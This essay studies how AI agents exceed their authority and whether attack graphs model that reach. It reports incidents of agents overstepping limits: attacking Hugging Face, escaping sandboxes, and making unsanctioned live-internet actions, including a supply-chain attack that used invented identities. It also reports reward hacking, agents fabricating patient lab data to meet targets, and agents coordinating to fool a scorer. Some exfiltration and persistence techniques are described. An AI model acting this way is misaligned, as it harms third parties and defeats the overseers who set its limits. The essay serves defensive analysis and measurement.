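Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt a task many times, score the attempts automatically, and adjust the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer often checks only the result. Suppose a training task cannot be completed as intended because a file is missing or a button does not exist. Every attempt that stays within bounds fails, so any success the model learns from on that task must involve going out of bounds.

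In one example from OpenAI's own training, the agent that changed the timestamp earned a reward. OpenAI found that such probing was particularly common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Another agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It used a flaw in the set-up to write files to the place where the original was stored, got access to the program and copied it into its answer, which also earned a reward.

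Out-of-bounds probing rose during one of OpenAI's training runs, as one would expect if rewards were teaching the habit. The rise doesn't prove that they were, because a model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model finds more flaws.

OpenAI cannot simply train its models to stop at the first obstacle, because customers want agents that keep going. It also points out that a good agent should often find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating. For example, an engineer who finds last year's solution in the version history saves time, but a test-taker who does the same is cheating.

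### Hard tasks and long runs

The ExploitGym test let OpenAI check whether difficulty and overreach went together. Across many attempts, no model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Wijk and colleagues report a higher figure for impossible tasks, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Both figures can be right if some attempts that OpenAI counted as correct used a different flaw, though neither report confirms this.

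OpenAI also varied the limit on each agent's reasoning, in some cases setting it far above what its products allow. The higher the limit, the more likely an agent was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board. Because OpenAI set these limits, this comparison is closer to an experiment than the one between hard and easy tasks.

Neither finding isolates the effect of task pressure. An agent with an impossible task tends to run longer because it never reaches an answer, and an agent that runs longer has more chances to come across a message board, whatever it is looking for. Some of the gap between 22% and 93% may therefore reflect time spent in the environment. But time alone doesn't explain why the agents were searching the repository, and Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, conclude that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat.

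Their account is that the agents hoped to find information on Hugging Face about how the scorer they expected to face worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to compute the secret string for any task. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained the wrong way.

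Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
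| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, so small differences mean little. It is still clear enough that nearly every agent wanted something connected with its test, though many had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. Hugging Face's private code and live systems, which an ordinary intruder might have sold or held to ransom, mattered to the agents mainly as places to look for clues.

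As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the string it had computed. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around such a scorer because they had inferred from a paper that it existed. A map of OpenAI's network could have been perfect without showing this scorer.

### Experiments that vary the pressure

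Real incidents mix pressure with ability and opportunity. To isolate the effect of pressure, researchers keep an agent's tools fixed and change only the pressure. They then measure the agent's propensity, which is how often it takes an available step over many runs.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents two tools that would achieve the same result, one safe and one dangerous. The instructions forbade using the dangerous tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that it had not caused it. The agent then received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, many from more senior people, about matters such as deadlines, financial losses or its replacement.

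Across twelve models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any message arrived and in 46.9% by the time the pressure reached its maximum. The increase varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2% to 10.5%, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 3.7% to 77.8%. When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered correctly more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rule does not explain why they used it.

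A weakness of the design is that the pressured runs were also much longer, with up to 156 turns against 12. If an agent had an independent 18.6% chance of misusing the tool at each of the thirteen levels of pressure, it would do so in 93% of runs even if the messages had no effect. The chances are surely not independent, since an agent that has declined several times will probably decline again, but length could explain part of the rise. There is also evidence that the messages matter. Over 90% of GPT-4o's misuse, for example, came immediately after a message, with no further attempt at the safe tool. All twelve models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

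Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested newer models in 40 scenarios where honest work falls short of a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day. The database held 30 eligible patients and 25 others whose laboratory result was 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. An agent using the model MiniMax M2.7 decided that these 25 results were probably typing errors, replaced them with invented ones and labelled the change a data quality correction. It needed no new access because it already had permission to write to the files.

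The rate of deliberate violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models were at 25% or above. Each scenario came in two versions with the same files and tools. One demanded the result, while the other only mentioned what a good result would be. Averaged over the twelve models, the violation rate was about 33% with the demand and 29% without it, so the explicit demand made little difference. Four AI models judged the runs, and at least three of them agreed in 96.5% of cases. However, Li and colleagues included no version in which honest work could reach the target, so their figures do not measure how much of the misconduct the unreachable target caused.

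A third experiment found that pressure had much less effect. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 trials with five models, independently varying how urgent the task was, whether the agent could still see the limits on its authority, and whether the system would let it take an unauthorised action. The agent always had a safe way to finish the task. Urgency raised the rate of unauthorised actions only from 14.5% to 17.7%.

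The outcome depended on whether the agent still had its instructions about what not to do. Long runs fill up the text a model can work with, so the software around it replaces older material with a summary. Ying and colleagues sometimes used a summary that kept the task but left out the prohibitions. When the prohibitions were missing and an unauthorised action was available, agents exceeded their authority in 49.3% of the less urgent runs and 60.7% of the urgent ones. In ten other kinds of task, all urgent, the rate was 62% without the prohibitions and zero in 250 runs with them in view.

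| Experiment | The intended route | What changed | Rate of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Always fails | Pressing messages, and a longer run | 18.6% to 46.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Cannot reach the target | Target mentioned or demanded | About 29% to 33% |
| Ying and colleagues | Always works | Urgency | 14.5% to 17.7% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Ying and colleagues tested urgency rather than task pressure. Their agents had a deadline, but the intended route worked. In the other two experiments the intended route did not work, and violations were common even under the mildest wording. This suggests that the obstacle matters more than the tone of the request, but does not establish it, because the three teams used different models, tasks and definitions of a violation. Running the same task with the intended route working in some trials and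 blocked in others would settle the question, but none of the teams did this.

*Permission Denied* (2026), which examines coding agents in locked-down environments, comes closest to that comparison. Under one strict set of restrictions, the system refused at least one action in about a third of 2,051 trials. The share was 14.4% for tasks the restrictions did not affect, 51.6% for tasks they affected and 67.8% for tasks they made impossible. Agents that ran into the block on network access kept trying and were refused an average of 10.5 times each. The study presents these as associations, not causes. A refused action is also not necessarily overreach, since an agent may only learn that it has no internet access by trying to use it.

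Ying and colleagues' results also show that agents can go too far even when nothing blocks them, simply because they have lost track of the limits. Similarly, most of the events Google DeepMind flagged in a million coding tasks came from misunderstanding or overeagerness.

### People who bypass security to get work done

Office workers have long behaved this way. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the time and trouble a rule took against what they thought it achieved. The researchers concluded that each person will put up with only a limited amount of this trouble, and they called that limit a compliance budget. Once it is used up, people start to look for ways round the rules.

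Koppel and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers for *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015). They found passwords taped to medical devices for a whole unit to share. Some staff put polystyrene cups over the sensors that would log them out when they walked away, and on some teams the most junior member had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. The staff did these things because patients were waiting and the computer slowed them down, not because they were attacking the hospital.

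An agent that borrows a colleague's token to finish its user's work is much more like these clinicians than like a burglar, because it too has a legitimate job and a real login. The lesson that Beautement and her co-authors drew for managers also applies, at least in part. People will not follow a rule for long if it makes their work impossible, so managers should find out what the work requires.

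The comparison has limits. A nurse's patience wears down over a shift and across every system she uses, whereas an agent normally starts each run afresh, and its pressure comes from its current task. She also knows her colleagues and could lose her job, so her workarounds tend to stay within what the ward regards as normal. Clinicians covered a sensor with a cup to keep a session open, but they did not generally take over the hospital's network to do it. An agent can find and exploit a software flaw in an afternoon, and it cannot tell from the size of its task that this would be out of proportion.

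### Whether a defender needs to know the motive

A defender can ignore motive when working out what an agent could reach at worst. The deployment key gives access to the repository to anyone who holds it, and the customer records are just as exposed whether the person reading them wants to sell them or to fix an address. Attack graphs leave out motive because an intruder's intentions are hard to know.

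Motive helps to predict when and where an agent will look for more access. An intruder may move at any time, but if task pressure is the main cause, an agent's attempts to gain access should cluster after failures, such as an expired login, a missing file or a refused request. The refusals in *Permission Denied* and the probing in OpenAI's training both fit this pattern. A security team with limited time could prioritize monitoring runs that have just hit an error.

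Agents also differ from attackers in what they go for. Analysts usually expect an attacker to head for whatever is most valuable. OpenAI's agents first went for a package repository, which few people would have ranked as a top target, because it was the tool they had. At the example firm, an agent that can't open last month's bank statement is more likely to try the accounts software than the salary letters, though the letters are more sensitive.

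A principal who knows the motive can also remove the obstacle, a remedy that nobody has against an intruder. Before the agent starts, the principal can check that the grant is enough for the task. The principal can also make it easy for the agent to stop and report that it cannot finish, but this is not reliable alone. In PropensityBench, agents could declare a task impossible at any level of pressure. GPT-4o did so more than any other model, at 52% of levels, but still used the forbidden tool in 46% of scenarios.

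These predictions are rough, and they help the principal far more than anyone else. A company in Hugging Face's position cannot know that someone else's agents are stuck on a test, so the defender's original reply still holds for it.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Task pressure also fails to explain some of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found agents that put their own tasks at risk to help others. Some left scripts that would run when the scorer checked their work and send details of the check to the message board. An agent that did this would already have finished and could gain nothing, but a malfunctioning script could make it fail. Others agreed to crash the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether a doctored copy would replace it. One agent volunteered to test a way of forcing its environment to restart. It never reported back, and the others posted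 warnings not to repeat the experiment.

Task pressure still explains part of this, though indirectly. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would reject them anyway because the computed string already appeared in their transcripts. Recruiters also looked for agents that had little time left. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects might already be near zero, which made the sacrifice rational. The agent that first proposed the scripts, however, judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit and deleted its script minutes before submitting its answer.

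In other cases, concern for its own score doesn't fully explain an agent's behaviour. Agents handed over their notes as their runs were ending and built tools for tasks they did not have. They also treated the group's behaviour as a reason in itself. One recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited both the impossible task and its peers' behaviour, and it is not obvious which influenced it more.

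Training may also have contributed. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. It later found that some models had learned to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this behavior. Helping whoever asks may therefore be a habit carried over from ordinary teamwork, unrelated to whether the task is possible.

A lone agent's search for access should end when its task does, but in a group, one agent's success leaves the others stuck. The scripts that reported on the scorer kept running for the group after the agents that wrote them had submitted their answers and shut down. A firm that runs many agents on shared systems therefore cannot assume that finishing one job ends the search.

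## Whether attack graphs overstate or understate an agent's reach

Attack graphs model an intruder who takes any open path and keeps whatever he gains. An agent might complete hundreds of tasks without taking an open path, and its access often lapses when its run ends, so the graph can overstate the agent's reach. The graph can also understate it, because the graph contains only the steps that somebody thought to include, and agents have found others.

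### Paths that agents leave alone

Reachability depends only on the network, but how likely an agent is to take an open step also depends on the model, its instructions and how its task is going. Any agent with a staff login at the example firm can reach the deployment key on the shared drive, and the attack graph shows this path whether or not the agent takes it. On most days the accounts agent will open the invoices, finish its work and never come across the key. On another day it may find the key and ignore it, or ask the head of accounts what to do.

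OpenAI has some evidence of how much propensity can change while the network stays the same. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the brief, generic instructions it uses in research with the standing instructions and harness (the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its run) from its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the product set-up could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

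OpenAI reports this hundredfold drop only as a ratio, so it could be a fall from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. One passage of its report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's harness, and another attributes it to Codex's. A harness can also remove tools, which closes some paths outright, and the result doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the instructions. Even so, an attack graph would probably not show most of a change this large, because it maps flaws, credentials and connections but not the agent's instructions.

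An agent's access also need not accumulate. Its session closes when its run ends, and many systems issue tokens that expire within hours. Suppose the firm runs one agent in the cloud, where it can read the shared drive but can't connect to the firm's network, and a second agent on the network that never opens the drive. The first agent finds the deployment key on the drive, but the key works only from a machine on the network, so neither agent can write to the code repository. An attack graph that treated the two agents as a single intruder would combine their access and wrongly show that the intruder could write to the repository.

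Expiry helps less if the agent obtains something that produces new credentials. The deployment key works until someone cancels it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took the key that the company's package repository uses to sign administrators' tokens. Anyone with that key could make a new token whenever the old one stopped working, and OpenAI notes that agents using it did not need to leave a program running on the machine to keep their access.

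### What the published rates measure

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters developers normally use to block hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI found by accident that agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

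| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate of 8% combines 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for Sol and zero for the rest. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. It proposed a change to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

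The conditions were unusual. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within bounds, although in other runs it had everything it needed and still went outside them. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but OpenAI says the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not.

Researchers disagree about how much such runs show. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, takes the results more seriously because similar behaviour at several developers suggests that it isn't a quirk of one company's training. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to apply the 21% to an agent that checks invoices, but it doesn't address Hobbhahn's concern about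 whether the behaviour will go away.

AISI then tested for the behaviour deliberately, in a simulation that touched no live systems and with the filters again off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model started from a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the figures apply to an agent that is already stuck. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

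According to AISI, the main limitation is that a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently, which could raise or lower the rates. The figures also count only completed attacks, so they leave out failed attempts and mix willingness with ability. Ability is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the two older models.

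OpenAI's own tests rank the models the other way round. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In workplace tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely to take excessive access or get around controls. OpenAI has an interest in a favourable result, and it added after the release that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting. The two rankings could both be right, because one comes mainly from ordinary coding work and the other from a hacking task that had already gone badly. If they are, a firm that chose the model with fewer flags in everyday work might be choosing the one more likely to attack somebody when it gets stuck.

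The most useful rate for an attack graph is how often an agent takes a step once it has reached the point where it could. Anthropic measured this by going back to the transcript of its model's attack on the GitHub project and restarting from one point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

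At the other extreme, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts from its own records that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about in its cybersecurity tests and no others of similar or greater severity. These figures can all be right, because few of the transcripts probably contained a comparable opportunity, whereas every replay began with one. A very low overall rate may therefore mean that an agent declines such opportunities, or only that it rarely encounters them.

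Better information doesn't necessarily make an agent less likely to take the decisive step. AISI also restarted Mythos 5 from a standard summary of its work, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and went ahead anyway, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. But in the experiments by Ying and colleagues, agents that could still see what the task prohibited mostly complied. The results might differ because those agents saw a rule while Mythos 5 was given a fact, but the models and tasks also differed.

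### Bayesian attack graphs

Attack graphs do not have to ignore probability. A Bayesian attack graph treats each node as a statement that is true or false, such as "the intruder controls the clerk's laptop", and gives it a probability that depends on the nodes leading directly to it. A step that needs several things at once can succeed only when all of them hold. Where several steps lead to the same node, the node stays false only if every one of them fails. If the available steps succeed independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, then

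P(node is true) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

Provided that the graph has no loops, the probability of any complete combination of true and false nodes is the product of these separate probabilities:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∏ P(*x*ᵢ | the nodes leading directly to *x*ᵢ)

The analyst can then reason forward from a compromise to its likely effects, or back from evidence to a likely compromise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder has a 20% chance of controlling the clerk's laptop. If he does control it, he has a 50% chance of finding the deployment key and using it from an unfamiliar machine. There is also a 2% chance that somebody uses the key from an unfamiliar machine for an unrelated reason. If the repository's log then shows the key in use from an unfamiliar machine, the chance that an intruder controls the laptop rises from 20% to about 86%, so a technician knows to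 check the laptop first.

The difficulty is where the probabilities come from. Analysts often derive them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scheme for rating software flaws. In version 2, the exploitability part of the score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on whether the attack works over a network, how complicated it is and how many times the attacker must log in. Analysts divide this number by ten and use the result as the probability that an attacker succeeds. A flaw that is simple to exploit remotely without logging in therefore gets a probability of 1.

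For an agent, the probability of a step has two parts:

P(agent takes the step) = P(agent attempts it) × P(attempt succeeds)

Exploit difficulty is evidence about whether an attempt at a step would succeed. An analyst modelling an intruder can often treat the chance of an attempt as close to 1, because the intruder came to attack. With an agent, the chance of an attempt may matter most. Using the deployment key exploits no flaw, so there is no difficulty to score, and an attempt from a machine on the network would almost certainly succeed. A graph based on difficulty would therefore give this step a probability near 1, even for an agent that takes it once a year. Such a graph would also have shown the research model in Anthropic's hacking test as certain to continue, although the model stopped while its access still worked.

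In principle, a Bayesian attack graph can handle this, because the calculation is the same wherever the probabilities come from. An analyst can add nodes for "the task is blocked" and "the agent can still see its instructions", then put measured propensities on the edges that follow. But a flaw's score is public and applies wherever the flaw exists, whereas a propensity has to be measured for a particular model, harness and kind of task, and may be out of date when any of them changes.

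### One key and a thousand tasks

A small calculation for the example firm shows why low propensities still matter. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that something blocks the accounts agent in 5% of its tasks. When that happens, the agent searches for another route 20% of the time, and each search turns up the deployment key. The agent then uses the key 30% of the time. The chance that it uses the key in any one task is

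0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003

or 0.3%. An attack graph reports that the agent can reach the repository, which is true but would be a poor forecast of what it will do this afternoon.

Over a year the forecast improves. If the agent performs 1,000 independent tasks, the chance that it uses the key at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so the attack graph is now nearly right. The firm would expect about three uses in the year, and the chance of at least one passes 50% after 231 tasks.

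| What the firm changes | Chance per task | Chance of at least one use in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 95% |
| Halves the number of blocked tasks | 0.15% | 78% |
| Cuts the use of found keys a hundredfold | 0.003% | 3% |
| Deletes the file and cancels the key | 0 | 0 |

A hundredfold reduction, like the one OpenAI reported for a different behaviour, would make a great difference to this firm. With the same reduction, a company that ran 100,000 such tasks would be back at 95%. Cancelling the key works however many tasks a company runs, but it blocks only this route.

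The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but runs of one model are not. Every run uses the same trained model and usually the same instructions, so a harmful tendency in one run is likely to appear in all of them. The runs also share an environment. If the accounts software fails, it may block two hundred tasks at once, and a key that one run can find is also available to the next.

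Suppose the 30% reflects the firm's uncertainty about its model, so that there is a 30% chance the model always uses a key it finds when it is stuck and a 70% chance it never does. The average is still 0.3% per task and three uses a year. But the chance of at least one use falls from 95% to about 30%, and if the model does use keys, the firm should expect about ten uses a year. Treating the runs as independent therefore overstates the chance of at least one incident and understates the chance of many.

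Runs can also influence each other directly. AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents reused them. In AISI's July test, most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The ten runs are therefore not independent, and the usual margin of error around 21% or 8% would be too narrow.

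### Steps that nobody listed

The discussion so far assumes that the attack graph includes the agent's path. The graph has no edge for a step that nobody listed, so analysts will count a resource as safe if the agent can reach it only by taking such a step.

Some of the steps missing from attack graphs use ordinary tools. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent wrote a web page containing a script, encoded the page in a long web address, and asked a public screenshot service to take a picture of it. The service's browser ran the script, which fetched information from elsewhere on the internet and wrote it into the page. The agent then read the information from the picture. OpenAI says the agent once obtained working cloud storage credentials this way. An analyst could well have known about the screenshot service but thought of it only as a way to get pictures.

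Other steps depend on people. The maintainer in AISI's July test recognised the malicious code and refused it. In the September simulation, according to Punto Informatico, a reviewer accepted the code after the agent had made some harmless contributions and posted supportive comments under other names. The route worked only in the second case, although the permissions were the same in both. Even asking for permission can open a path nobody intended. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked before attacking, and the automated reply was to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

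An agent can also change the network after the analyst has mapped it. When OpenAI removed its agents from the package repository on 20 July 2026, it deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created. The day before, agents had set up public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud, which pass internet traffic to machines inside. OpenAI says the load balancers may have exposed some internal systems. A map from the previous week would show neither the accounts nor the load balancers, which an outside intruder might also have used.

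Pooling discoveries adds paths that no single agent has. Let *R*(*A*) be everything reachable from one agent's starting access *A*, and *R*(*B*) the same for another. If the two share what they find, then together they can reach

*R*(*A* ∪ *B*) ⊇ *R*(*A*) ∪ *R*(*B*)

and the left side is often larger. The cloud agent with the deployment key and the agent on the firm's network could not write to the repository separately. If the first leaves the key where the second will find it, the second can. An analyst who draws one graph per agent will miss this, and one who merges all the agents will include many combinations that never happen.

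Information can also be useful to an agent, even when it gives no new access by itself. AISI's *Blog* describes an April 2026 experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's own platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation it was in and one of its human operators. Most attack graphs have no node for such information, although it would help anyone who wanted to send the operator a convincing request.

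Attack graphs can also miss flaws that nobody knows about. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with help from SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review the network's security design. AISI had not deliberately planted a route to the target, and the models started with a connection to the network but no credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that the models found attack paths "that we did not intentionally place". GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it.

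One of the openings existed because the builders had misconfigured a router. This let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could contact protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists this among the test's limitations, since the models started from a better position than AISI had intended. The error also shows how an attack graph can understate an agent's reach. Specialists in attack paths had worked on this network, but a graph drawn from their design would not have contained the connection.

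The test shows less about real offices, because nobody was watching for intruders, AISI had switched off one important Windows protection, and the network had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The models were also told to attack, so the result shows only their ability, and a human intruder using the same model would gain the same advantage. Attack graphs leave out unknown flaws, so they understate a human intruder's reach as well as an agent's.

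The cost may be the more important number. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An analyst who leaves unknown flaws off the graph is in effect assuming that finding one is too much trouble for an attacker. That was often reasonable when it took a skilled specialist weeks, but it is much less reasonable for an agent that will keep looking because its task is unfinished.

### Goals an intruder would not have

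An analyst who builds a graph backwards from the firm's most valuable assets will also leave out anything nobody thought worth stealing. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took two files that a thief would probably have ignored, both from CyberGym, another set of hacking exercises. They downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. They also took a 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

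At the example firm, an engineer might ask an agent to make new code pass its automated checks. The agent may try to get the file of expected results so that it can copy or change the answers. An intruder is unlikely to want this file, and a graph that starts from the customer records may not include it. The file itself matters little, but to get it the agent might take over the build server, which also holds the database password.

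This omission is easier to fix than the others, because tools such as MulVAL can also run without a goal and list everything within the agent's reach. The list will be long, and someone still has to guess which entries the agent would find attractive if its task were blocked.

### BloodHound's map of Microsoft agents

In July 2026, SpecterOps released a BloodHound extension that covers AI agents on several Microsoft platforms, which use Entra to manage identities. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) starts from the problem that an agent often acts under a different identity from the one that invoked it.

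For example, an employee with few permissions may use an agent that a senior colleague built and connected to the company's cloud storage with his own login. When she asks the agent for a document, the storage system checks his permissions instead of hers. BloodHound records this relationship as AZAgent_ActsAs, so a path can run from the employee through the agent to her colleague's identity, and then to whatever he can open.

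The extension also maps:

- agents that anyone with the link can use, without logging in, while the agent acts under a real employee's identity
- blueprints, which are templates that can control many agent identities at once
- automated workflows that an agent can start, and the connections those workflows use
- the link from an agent's identity to its existing account in Entra, so that a path can continue into the rest of the company's cloud.

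This improves on a graph that leaves agents out. The employee, the agent and the storage system correspond to Bob, Alice and the file in Miller's example. Permission checks don't reveal Bob's authority over the file, but BloodHound can now show this kind of authority as a path.

BloodHound deliberately omits relationships that its collector cannot yet confirm, including who can share a connection and who can run a workflow without being able to edit it. Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if its edges have defensible meanings. Omitting unconfirmed relationships keeps false paths out of the graph, but it also makes the absence of a path weak evidence that none exists. Coverage of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers who build agents, is partial, and support for connections between agents there is still under development. The collector also does not read stored credentials, so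 this extension alone would not reveal a deployment key in a document on the shared drive.

Other gaps come from the attacker's viewpoint. Shamir asks what an attacker can do through agents, and "who can make it do it, under whose identity", so the agent is usually a means for someone else to reach a target. A defender could instead start the path at the agent's own identity and get a useful list of what its permissions let it reach. But none of the relationships Shamir describes records what the principal wanted, whether the task is blocked, or how often this agent uses an open path. An agent that used its maker's login only for the documents it needed would have the same attack graph as one that copied the whole store.

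### The case for planning around the worst case

A defender might accept that propensity matters and still not rely on it. The firm can replace its agent's model in an afternoon, and the old propensities may not apply to the new one. Someone who plants instructions in a document can also keep changing the wording until the agent does what he wants, however it behaves on an ordinary day. As in the thousand-task calculation, an organisation that runs enough tasks will eventually see most things its agents are at all inclined to do. Removing an unnecessary path also often takes little work, and the example firm can justify deleting the file with the key without studying how its agent behaves.

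This is convincing for paths that serve no purpose, but it helps less with paths the firm needs. The engineer's agent needs to write to the code repository, and the build server needs the database password. A worst-case analysis marks that path as always open, which doesn't help the firm decide whether to accept the risk, pay someone to read each change, or stop using the agent.

An attack graph's worst case also covers only the steps the graph lists. Miller's reliable "no" depends on a complete account of who can affect what, which is hard to achieve when an agent can invent a new use for a screenshot service. An attack graph can therefore overstate what an agent will do in a typical run and understate what it could do in an unusual one, even on the same network. These errors don't cancel out, because the first concerns how often the agent takes known steps and the second concerns steps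 missing from the graph.

The methods answer different questions, and a firm that needs more than one answer will need more than one method.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does any known path lead from this access to that resource? | Attack graph |
| How likely is an attacker to get there, and what does an alert imply? | Bayesian attack graph |
| How often does this agent take the step when it can? | Repeated runs from the point where the step is open |
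| How often has it happened in our own work? | Review of transcripts and logs |
| Which paths have we failed to list? | A search by red teams or by agents |

Defenders can use the same abilities that help an AI agent find attack paths. AISI says that in July 2026 its engineers had frontier models check its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search can prove that a path exists, but others may remain even when it finds no more.

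Measuring propensity takes many runs when the events are rare. If the true rate were 0.3% per task, a firm would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 1,000 independent tasks pass without incident, so a clean record of that length would only just be evidence against that rate. The firm can test much faster by starting at the decision. It can copy its systems, replace the real key with a harmless one, block the task and place the agent at the moment it finds the key. At the invented rate of 30%, twenty such trials should produce about six uses of the key. The firm can then use its ordinary logs to estimate how often tasks are blocked and how often the agent goes looking.
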